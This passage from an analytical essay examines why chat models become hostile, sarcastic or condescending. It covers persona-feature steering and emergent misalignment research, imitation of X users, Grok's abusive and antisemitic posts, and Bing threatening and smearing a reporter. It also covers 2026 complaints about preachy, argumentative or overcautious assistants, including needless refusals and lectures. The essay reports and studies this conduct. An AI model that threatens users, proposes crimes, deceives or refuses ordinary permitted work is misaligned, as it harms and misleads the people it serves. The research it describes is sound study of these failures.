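Each d is a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as the original. Each a is the strength of that direction at this token. Training brings the sum as close as possible to the original list while allowing only a few of the strengths to be above zero. Because of this limit, the directions have to be useful in many texts. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used an autoencoder that replaces 4,096 numbers from the small chat model Llama 3.1 8B with 64 directions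 from a stock of about 131,000.

Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. To interpret a direction, or "feature", researchers read the passages where it is strongest and give it a name. A name like "toxic persona" is therefore an interpretation, and researchers test it by steering the model:

new activity = old activity + α × d

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If the model's behavior changes as expected from the feature's name, the feature probably helps cause that behavior.

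### The toxic and sarcastic personas in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this method at OpenAI to study a side effect of training. When they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about one subject, such as car maintenance, it also gave malicious answers about other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, one version suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

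The researchers had an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on activity from GPT-4o's pretraining text. They measured each feature's average strength on 44 test questions before and after the training on bad advice, and picked out 1,000 features that had become stronger. Then they steered the ordinary GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that produced the most malicious answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. Five of the ten bear on tone:

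| Feature | Web text in which it is strongest |
|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Quotations from morally questionable characters |
| Sarcastic advice | Long satirical passages of bad advice |
| Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic remarks in reported speech |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic lines from fictional characters |
| Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and other experiences |

Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Weakening it in the versions trained on bad advice suppressed their malicious answers. The toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas the sarcasm and satire feature could also make answers factually wrong.

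The toxic persona feature was also strongly active when users tried to get around the chatbot's rules by assigning it a character, and the three sarcasm features were strongly active when users asked for a sarcastic assistant. The finished chat model therefore used the same internal patterns for these requests as for villains and satirists on the web.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues also supports the idea that tuning covers behavior without removing it. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice. The model received only a score and no malicious text to copy, but it still became malicious on other subjects, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. They suggest that the training drew on something the model already contained. A version without safety training became considerably more malicious than the ordinary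 one, so safety training gave some protection.

In another experiment, researchers repaired a GPT-4o that had become malicious after training on insecure code. Fewer than 150 examples of secure code removed practically all the malicious answers. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%. But the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the wider malice without fully undoing the training that caused it. Ordinary post-training may do much the same to hostility learned from the web, though the researchers didn't test that.

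The test counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical, so these experiments did not measure rudeness. A polite plan for a bank robbery would count, but a jeering correction of the Great Wall user would not. The experiments show that GPT-4o kept internal patterns for toxic and sarcastic characters, but nobody checked how often steering made it insult the user.

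### Tracing the features to web pages

Wang and colleagues named the features by looking for strong examples of them in WebText, the web pages OpenAI gathered for GPT-2. WebText left out Reddit comments, so the search was unlikely to find arguments between Reddit users.

In August 2026, Vetter and colleagues searched more widely, first repeating the steering experiments on four open chat models with up to 27 billion parameters. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, these models gave malicious answers 17–35% of the time. Strengthening a single feature in the otherwise well-behaved Gemma 3 27B raised its rate of malicious answers to 62%. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect in the three models where the researchers tried them.

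Steering could also repair a model. In Gemma 2 9B, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut malicious answers from 27.5% to 1.25%. Tentative language and benign answers may be linked inside that model, even though a person can easily write one without the other.

The researchers then took one million pages, split equally among 24 topics, from the web-crawl portion of an open pretraining dataset. For each of 23 features that had caused malicious answers, they read the pages on which the feature had the highest average activity. Many were about villains, or domination and abuse. Features related to sarcasm were most active on pages that covered very different subjects but shared a tone of irony, mockery and cynical criticism. Most of the top pages were blogs and opinion posts on political or moral questions, or fan sites' descriptions of fictional characters.

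This is only weak evidence that forum quarrels are the source. An opinion blog can resemble a combative forum post, and models may well have learned something about how to argue from the mockery on such pages. But they can also learn the same patterns from fiction, such as a bully's dialogue in a novel. The study classified pages by topic, not format, so it doesn't report a share for forums or comment sections.

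Villains were also likely to appear because Vetter and colleagues kept features that led models to propose cruel or illegal things, and these would be strong in stories about cruel people. A search that began with features for condescension, or for refusing to concede a point, might have found many more forum threads.

The model didn't necessarily learn a feature from the pages that activate it. The four models' developers haven't published their training data, so the researchers don't know whether any of these pages were in it. To show that the pages mattered, someone would have to pretrain the models again without them. Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment varied the pretraining text, but in a far smaller model.

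Vetter and colleagues trained finished chat models, each on the top 1,000 pages for one feature. The intended feature became stronger in 21 of 23 cases, so the search had found relevant text. But training on cleaned-up versions of the human-written pages never reliably made a model give malicious answers. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that was also incoherent 32% of the time.

AI-written questions and answers on the same themes worked better, raising Gemma 3's rate to 10.4%. Similar AI-written material based on random pages raised it to only 4.0% at the same training speed, so the themes mattered as well as the format. The researchers suggest, as one possible interpretation, that the model already has the persona from pretraining and a small amount of new training attaches it to the assistant's role, which fits the idea of covering.

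### Imitating people on X

If combative speech is still available after tuning, showing a chat model some of it might be enough to bring it out. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, using posts by 1,186 people about the 2024 American election on X. Six chat models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek replied to the same posts these people had replied to. In one condition, the model was told only the person's political leaning. In the other, it was given the person's usernames, profile and 30 of their posts, and was told that the posts showed the person's personality and tone.

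The researchers counted a reply as toxic if it scored above 0.6 on Perspective API, and about 5% of the human replies did. When the models were given a political leaning but not the 30 posts, few of their replies were toxic, even though they also had the thread they were joining. Adding the 30 posts raised toxicity, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 exceeded the human rate.

To see whether the models were exaggerating, Nudo and colleagues ranked each reply against the posts in its prompt:

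percentile = posts with the same or a lower toxicity score ÷ 30

If a model's reply were just another post by the same person, it would outscore all 30 of that person's posts about once in 31 times, or 3%. For nearly all the models, replies were concentrated above the middle of the range, and those from Google's models peaked sharply at the very top. People may be ruder than usual when they answer a provocative post, so a reply above someone's average isn't always an exaggeration. The comparison with the 5% rate is fairer, because there the people and the models were answering the same posts.

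The models also exaggerated other things. DeepSeek's larger model used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did, and campaign hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10–15 times as often. Imitation seems to amplify whatever makes a person recognisable, including hostility if that is part of their style. Hostile imitations therefore don't show that the models had a suppressed hostile default.

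In Sotto Porat and Rabinovich's study, chat models imitating Reddit users were more agreeable than the real users. But the models weren't shown particular people's posts, and many of the questions were about calmer subjects than an election. Telling a model to sound like social media therefore doesn't always make it hostile, and showing it posts from someone in a political argument seems much more likely to do so.

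### Retraining on tweets

Further training changes the model itself, whereas showing it some posts affects one conversation. In *When Detection Fails* (June 2025), Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko trained four chat models on small sets of tweets from 2019. They had each model write tweets about 11 controversial subjects, including abortion and Brexit, and compared the results with 11,000 real tweets. Their tables label the models "base" before this extra training, but they were already finished chat models, not base models in the usual sense.

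The table shows the average score for offensive language, which they based on a word list. The real tweets averaged 0.021.

| Chat model | Before training on tweets | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0086 | 0.021 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0085 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.011 | 0.019 |

All four models started at about half the human average or less and ended very close to it. Swearing also returned. About 3.5% of the real tweets contained a swear word, and the retrained models swore at a similar rate. Dawkins and colleagues note that the training tweets were mild enough to pass OpenAI's content moderation and came from a different sample than the comparison tweets.

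This is good evidence that post-training hadn't erased the vocabulary. The larger training set held only 2,000 tweets. If 3.5% of those contained swearing, that is about 70 examples, far too few to teach a model how English speakers swear, but perhaps enough to teach it how often to swear. The models may therefore have copied the rate in the new examples, so the result doesn't show that they returned to a rate learned in pretraining.

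The models also picked up other features of the human tweets. GPT-4o had used nearly ten times as many emoji as the human writers, but only about 1.5 times as many after retraining. Its tweets became shorter and much closer to the human ones on most other language measures. The offensive words apparently came back as part of a broader style that included tweet length and punctuation.

An offensive word also doesn't have to insult anyone. These retrained models might have answered a polite question civilly, but the study tested only tweets.

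### How often Grok is abusive

These experiments put chat models in artificial situations, but Grok replies to people on X every day, often in the middle of an argument. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 1.1 million posts from threads in which Grok took part between March and early October 2025. Users often asked it to settle political disputes. The researchers ran Grok's replies through the toxicity classifier Detoxify and read every reply it flagged.

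Detoxify flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%, which implies a total of roughly 400,000. It labeled 63 of them as insults, about one reply in 6,500. This probably undercounts insults, because the program gave each reply a single label and checked for obscenity first.

Migliarini and colleagues found two common causes. Sometimes a user had asked Grok to play a character, such as when someone wanted a condolence message translated in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with swearing. In other cases Grok mirrored the user's tone. One user swore at it after asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok told him to "chill" and explained, with plenty of swearing, that heat changes the proteins in muscle. The reply was obscene but more friendly than hostile. In a clearly hostile reply, Grok called a user a "dipshit" before correcting him about a deleted government web page.

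Users who tried to provoke Grok usually failed. When one user wanted to see an AI go on a three-day drinking binge, Grok joked about not having a body and offered to analyze cocktail recipes.

The 0.09% figure is an average over all of Grok's replies, most of them presumably to people who weren't abusing it. It doesn't show how often Grok answered hostile messages with hostility, and that rate could be many times higher.

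The true average is also higher than 0.09%, because the researchers could collect only posts that were still online. They found no identity attacks, although Grok had posted antisemitic remarks in July, the middle of the period. xAI was deleting posts at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The researchers also halved their sampling that month. Their program checked for identity attacks last, so it would have counted an antisemitic insult as an ordinary insult.

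### Bing in February 2023

The best-known case of a chatbot quarrelling with its user is Microsoft's Bing, in the month it launched. In a long conversation with an Associated Press reporter, Bing complained about news coverage of its mistakes and denied having made any. The agency's story, carried by NBC DFW, says Bing became more hostile when the reporter asked it to explain itself. It threatened to expose the reporter for spreading falsehoods and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. It also compared the reporter to Hitler, as "one of the most evil and worst people in history". According to Fortune (2023), it also said the reporter had an ugly face and bad teeth. Elon Musk praised it as "Based AI".

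This was both confident and combative, and it was directed at the user. Microsoft had already described such behavior in general terms in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unsuitable answers. Microsoft said the likely reasons were that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's questions, which could produce "a style we didn't intend". B&T's *Microsoft Hits The Brakes On Bing AI Chatbot* reported that Microsoft then limited the length of chats.

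Microsoft could see from its records that long chats went wrong, but its post stated the causes only as beliefs and described no experiment to test them. Tone mirroring is a plausible explanation when a user has been rude. It fits the Associated Press conversation less well, because the published accounts describe the reporter challenging Bing's accuracy, not insulting it.

The length of the conversation may matter more there. A chat model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so once Bing had written one indignant denial, another became more likely and a calm apology less likely. The model would then be mirroring its own tone, and limiting the length of a chat would help prevent that. This is an inference from how such models work, and Microsoft did not confirm it.

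Willison also passed on a suggestion about Bing's training from the writer Gwern Branwen, that Microsoft had licensed an advanced OpenAI model and released it in a hurry without OpenAI's RLHF. Microsoft (2023) later confirmed that Bing ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-4, which Microsoft had spent months adapting before OpenAI released it to the public. The suggestion about RLHF remained a guess. If it is right, Bing shows how a chatbot can behave with too little tuning, but it is weak evidence on whether hostility survives RLHF.

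### Grok in July 2025

xAI gave a more detailed account of Grok's antisemitic posts of July 8, 2025. The company blamed an update to code that ran before the model received a post, and said the update had been active for 16 hours. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes its claim that this was "independent of the underlying language model".

To find the cause, xAI varied the instructions and compared the results. It blamed the lines about giving offence and matching a post's tone, along with one that told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. xAI said in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that the instructions led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread instead of answering responsibly or refusing.

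Unlike Bing, which attacked the person it was talking to, Grok joined some of its users in attacking other people. Early models trained on Reddit also tended to side with offensive commenters, but in Grok's case an instruction encouraged this.

xAI's explanation changed over the week. On the day of the posts, it said that with the help of X's users it could quickly "identify and update the model", according to Bloomberg Government. Days later it said that the model wasn't the cause. Journalists had meanwhile focused on another instruction, from xAI's published prompt, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed that line on the Tuesday. It wasn't among the three that xAI later blamed.

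Others pointed to training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told the radio network NPR that he wasn't surprised, because developers first train such models on unfiltered online data. The fact-checking site PolitiFact similarly concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on "likely played a role" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Neither had access to the training data, so these were informed guesses.

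xAI's experiments are better evidence, although only xAI could check them. If the posts stopped when it took the instructions out, the instructions were a necessary part of the cause. That doesn't make the model irrelevant. When Nudo and colleagues gave six models the same kind of prompt, some wrote far more toxic replies than others. A test that put Grok's July instructions and the same threads into several other chat models would show how much of the hostility was particular to Grok.

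If xAI is right that the model itself hadn't changed, however, training data can't explain why Grok started calling itself MechaHitler when it did. The same model, trained on the same text, wasn't doing so a week earlier.

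## Why some assistants of 2026 were called argumentative or condescending

Bing and Grok turned abusive in long disputes or under unusual instructions. In 2026, people complained about milder behavior in response to ordinary questions, saying that ChatGPT talked down to them and Claude argued with them. These complaints are harder to explain by inheritance from online discussion, because they concern a chatbot's default behavior after its developer has worked on its tone.

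### Telling users to take a breath

Users of GPT-5.2 Instant said it treated them as if they were panicking when they only wanted information. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, they felt "infantilized" by reminders to "take a breath" and "stop spiraling", and some cancelled their subscriptions.

OpenAI conceded much of this when it updated the model on March 3, 2026. According to *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the old model sometimes sounded "cringe" and overbearing, and assumed too much about users' intentions or emotions. The company also admitted that the model could be preachy about sensitive topics, and promised fewer caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing".

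OpenAI probably uses "declarative phrasing" to mean pronouncements about the user, not certainty about facts. It doesn't define the term, but it later mentions "unnecessary proclamations" together with the phrase "Stop. Take a breath." The two promises therefore probably don't conflict, even though caveats express doubt and declarations express certainty.

In one of the post's examples, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant begins by assuring them that they aren't broken, though they hadn't suggested they were. OpenAI praises GPT-5.3 Instant for dropping this remark, but its answer also opens with reassurance (there usually isn't "something wrong with them") and ends by saying that it's not a personal failure. In another example, a user wants trajectory calculations for long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant first explains at length that it won't help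 anyone hit a real target, then teaches the physics anyway. GPT-5.3 Instant asks for the weight of the arrow and proceeds without the disclaimer.

OpenAI chose these examples itself. It reported that the new model's hallucination rate on subjects such as medicine and law was 26.8% lower with web search. But it gave no such figure for tone, so we don't know how often GPT-5.2 Instant talked down to people or how much the update helped.

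### Claude and the last word

The complaints about Claude describe something more like a forum quarrel. In June 2026, Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, wrote in *Why Is Claude Turning Into An Asshole?* that Claude had begun to frame everything as an argument. He said it gave caveats about things he hadn't said and quibbled over his wording. If he won an argument by making it search the web, he wrote, it raised less and less relevant points to get the last word. He says the problem began with Opus 4.7, eased in Opus 4.8 and became "insufferable" with Fable.

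This tone is combative but contains no open insults, so a toxicity classifier would probably miss it. As a check, Cohen put the same question to the older Opus 4.6, which gave a bland but reasonable answer. He then showed it Fable's reply, which it called obnoxious. He doesn't say how many times he tried this. Opus 4.6 had also just answered the question, so it may have favored an answer like its own.

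Some users of Opus 4.8 complained instead about its caveats. Anthropic released the model on May 28, 2026, and presented honesty as one of its most prominent improvements. It was more likely to flag uncertainties about its work and, Anthropic said, about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. The next day a Reddit user complained that every response came with "a little asterisk", and missed the Claude that "was just wrong sometimes and didn't tell me about it". Gizmodo's *Claude Got an ‘Honesty’ Upgrade* quotes this complaint but adds that the critics don't seem to be a majority. Another Reddit user defended the change and wanted chatbots to move towards "maximal truth".

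There is a good case for the change, because a programmer who doesn't hear about a flaw today may have to find it later, after other work has come to depend on the code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of Opus 4.8, compares six Claude models on four tests of factual recall. Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers on all four, mainly by declining to answer when it was unsure. Its score for right answers minus wrong ones was about the same as Opus 4.7's, so it gave up roughly one right answer for each wrong answer it avoided. That is a good trade for anyone who would be worse off with a false answer than with none.

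Opus 4.8 also did best on a test of false premises. Each model got two questions about something that doesn't exist, one direct ("Does X exist?") and one that assumed it did ("How is X usually applied?"). A model passed only if it rejected the premise both times. The Great Wall user could benefit from a model that does this, even if he didn't enjoy it.

Some customers had asked for this independence. The launch post for Opus 4.7 quotes a technology executive who liked its "more opinionated perspective, rather than simply agreeing with the user". Anthropic picked that testimonial to sell the model, so it isn't a fair sample of opinion, but it suggests that some customers may have liked the same trait that annoyed others.

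Still, the defence answers only some of the complaints. It applies when a chatbot flags a weakness in its own code, because the chatbot is then expressing less confidence. But a chatbot that corrects a detail nobody cares about may be expressing a great deal of confidence, and it isn't necessarily being more honest.

### What has been measured

People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained to Anthropic about overconfidence, "excessive argumentativeness on factual claims", bad tone in refusals, mild sycophancy, and a habit of telling users to go to bed. Anthropic therefore knew of the problem, but the feedback was informal, and the company's report doesn't give the number of testers who mentioned it.

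For its main behavioral audit, Anthropic had AI investigators test each model in about 2,600 simulated sessions and AI judges score the results. Opus 4.8 scored as high on warmth as the best recent Claude models, and it refused harmless requests less often than Opus 4.7. The audit's definition of warmth includes a positive attitude towards the user even when disagreeing, which comes close to what Cohen missed. But the audit's listed measures don't include condescension or argumentativeness, and a generally warm model could still quibble.

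Anthropic acknowledges that some of the testers' feedback doesn't match its measurements. For example, testers reported overconfidence, but a dedicated test showed a tenth as much as in Opus 4.7. Both could be right, because the testers were complaining about factual claims, while Anthropic presents the test as evidence about the model's honesty when it carries out tasks.

In the blog post *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model* (2026), micjm tried to measure condescension directly. An automated judge read the final messages from 3,000 contests between coding agents, without knowing which model wrote which, and picked the more condescending message in each pair. micjm then converted these choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked as the most condescending of 12 models, and GPT-6.2 Sol as the least.

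When the judge could also answer "neither", it did so 95% of the time. If it judged all 3,000 pairs this way, it found a noticeable difference in only about 150. Each pair involves two models, so that is about 25 pairs per model. The ranking may therefore reflect very small differences between otherwise civil messages. The post also doesn't describe any check of the judge against human opinion, and a coding agent's closing report isn't much like a conversation about the news.

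The same judge rated the messages for confidence. Models that people voted for more often on the site tended to be more condescending (a correlation of 0.57), but they weren't more confident. With only 12 models, the link with condescension could be chance (p = 0.052). If the link is real, either people slightly prefer condescending models or more capable models condescend more. A simple preference for confident answers wouldn't explain it.

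Cohen based his ranking of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable on his own conversations. Horn's post *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* (2026), also based on personal conversations, complains of needless hedges and small disagreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. For example, Horn describes Opus 5.5 calling a claim literally wrong but a weaker version "plausible and worth taking seriously", and says the model uses such language almost regardless of whether the claim is true.

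### What each explanation predicts

Bram Cohen offers four possible causes: too many safety guardrails, a clumsy attempt to reduce sycophancy, too much Reddit in the training data, and a focus on coding. A reader of his blog refined the coding explanation, suggesting that models become less agreeable as their training tasks get longer. Two other possible explanations are honesty training and selective reporting by annoyed users.

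| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Forum text | Similar quarrelling in all versions trained on similar text |
| Correction of flattery | Less agreement with users, including users who are right |
| Honesty training | More caveats about the model's own claims, and fewer false claims |
| Safety caution | Lectures and suspicion, mostly about sensitive subjects |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks | Worse conversation from the models that are best at coding |
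| Selective reporting | Contradictory accounts, and little difference in blind comparisons |

Several of these could be true at once, and the two companies' problems needn't have the same cause.

### Forum text and timing

If Cohen is right that Opus 4.6 was reasonable and Opus 4.7 was not, forum text can explain the difference only if the collection used for training changed between the two versions, which is possible. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8's training data only as a mix of public internet text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It doesn't say how much came from forums or compare the data with that of earlier versions.

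Opus 4.8's own training provides better evidence. Anthropic shared several snapshots, or saved versions, with testers, who also complained that the earlier ones had a colder tone and hedged too much. Anthropic tested the model throughout post-training, so these snapshots presumably had the same pretraining. If so, the tone changed noticeably even though every snapshot had learned from the same forum text.

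However, Anthropic says that none of the testers' feedback was fully new compared with past models, which weakens the timing argument. Claude may have been argumentative before Opus 4.7, and Cohen may have been late to notice a gradual change.

The wording is also only limited evidence of where the tone came from. Quibbling to get the last word sounds like Reddit, and "you're not broken" sounds more like a self-help book, but models are trained on plenty of both, and later training could bring out either. Claude may have learned how people quibble from forum text but started quibbling more for some other reason.

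### Flattery, honesty and caution

After OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, developers had reason to discourage agreement. Anthropic's measure of sycophancy shows how this could go too far. In a passage quoted in *31 posts tagged “ai-personality”* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic says its classifier looked for signs such as willingness to push back and to "maintain positions when challenged". It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships.

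A model that sticks to a correct answer when challenged should score well on such a test. But if developers rewarded disagreement without checking who was right, the model could learn to argue with everybody. This would explain Cohen's complaints better than honesty training does, since he says that Claude kept arguing after a search had proved him right. It would also explain why Horn noticed the habit in two companies' models. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic made this mistake, and its testers still found Opus 4.8 mildly sycophantic.

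Honesty training is a very good explanation for the complaints about asterisks, which began the day after Anthropic released a model it had advertised as more likely to flag doubts. The model did make fewer false claims. But honesty training is a poor explanation for Cohen's account, because he found Opus 4.8 less irritating than its predecessor. The new caveats also show that a chatbot doesn't have to keep the unhedged style that raters encourage when they favor answers without doubt.

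Safety caution is the best explanation for GPT-5.2 Instant's tone. OpenAI linked the preachiness to sensitive topics, and in its archery example the model lectures about a danger before answering. Samaa TV infers that the soothing language is connected to lawsuits over chatbots' alleged effects on users' mental health. A company facing such lawsuits would have good reason to make its chatbot comfort people who seem distressed, and the chatbot will sound condescending when it comforts someone who isn't.

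The evidence on Claude is more mixed. Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026) describes a writer who wanted help with a story about aliens whose documents cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused, even after he explained that it was fiction. He suspects that Anthropic tightened its guardrails to satisfy the US government, which had treated Fable 5 as a security risk. But Reddit users were complaining about Opus 4.8 before Anthropic released Fable, and Cohen's arguments about the news had little to do with dangerous subjects.

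The writer also had trouble with Sonnet 4.6, which is older than Opus 4.8. If an older model became more difficult that summer, Anthropic may have changed something outside the model, such as the app's instructions or a separate safety filter. The system card wouldn't show this, because Anthropic says its assessment doesn't cover changes to its apps or external safeguards.

### Training on long tasks

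Cohen believes that Claude has become worse at conversation as it has become better at coding, because companies compete on coding scores and make their money from coding. The correlation between condescension and votes in the coding contests is only weak evidence for this. Nobody has published a comparison of two copies of a model, one trained on the long coding tasks and one trained without them.

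Changes to such training can affect a model's character. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, then found that this had contributed to dishonesty and other bad behavior. It left that training out of Opus 4.8. A model that has practised dealing with opponents might well treat a user as one, and Cohen found Opus 4.8 easier to talk to than Opus 4.7. But this explanation is speculation. Anthropic didn't report any effect on argumentativeness, and the explanation wouldn't account for Fable's behavior.

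This explanation doesn't suit GPT-5.2 Instant, which OpenAI offered for everyday conversation and which annoyed people by being too soothing.

### Selective reporting

People who have just lost an argument with a chatbot are more likely to write about it than people who got a useful answer. Their accounts also conflict. Cohen says the trouble started with Opus 4.7, but the Android Authority writer found that model among the least troublesome. Cohen calls Sonnet 4.6 the best Claude model for talking about anything human, while the Android Authority writer lists it among the worst for pushback.

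Some of this could be chance. When the Android Authority writer repeated his prompts about the aliens in a new conversation with the same model, it went along with the story. He later pushed three models as far as he could and met serious resistance in only one of about six chats.

The course of a conversation may matter too. A reader of Cohen's blog asked Opus 4.8 the same question in two threads and got opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In one thread, the model had already been arguing with him about something else. One quibble could have led to the next, as may have happened with Bing. This would make the same model seem quarrelsome to one person and pleasant to another.

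Selective reporting probably makes the behavior seem more common than it was, but it can't fully explain the complaints. OpenAI changed its model in response to the criticism, and Anthropic's own testers reported argumentativeness in Opus 4.8 before the public had used it.

### The cost of a gentler tone

Making a chatbot nicer, the obvious remedy, can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make each one warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They trained five chat models on the rewritten replies, then tested them with questions on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

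The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees with him.

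The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model, so they hadn't simply become less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The extra errors therefore seem to have come from the warmth rather than from further training itself. The researchers suggest that models may have learned from human conversation that kind people avoid contradicting others. If so, the models did inherit a habit from people, but one that is almost the opposite of combativeness.

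Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. When users stated wrong beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another. Another reader advised Cohen to tell Claude to be friendly and gentle and to prefer "mutual understanding to an argument". He says he has never noticed the problem with his own settings, but an instruction to avoid arguments may also discourage corrections the user needs.

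A user could instead ask for politeness and correction separately, for example, "Be polite and skip minor quibbles, but tell me if I'm wrong about something that matters." Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test an instruction like this, so it may not avoid the loss of accuracy. They also used models from 2024 and a simple form of training, and they don't claim that every way of making a model warm reduces its accuracy. Anthropic's audit found Opus 4.8 as warm as the company's best recent models, while it made fewer factual errors, which is some evidence that warmth needn't reduce accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but it isn't yet known whether that would preserve both qualities.
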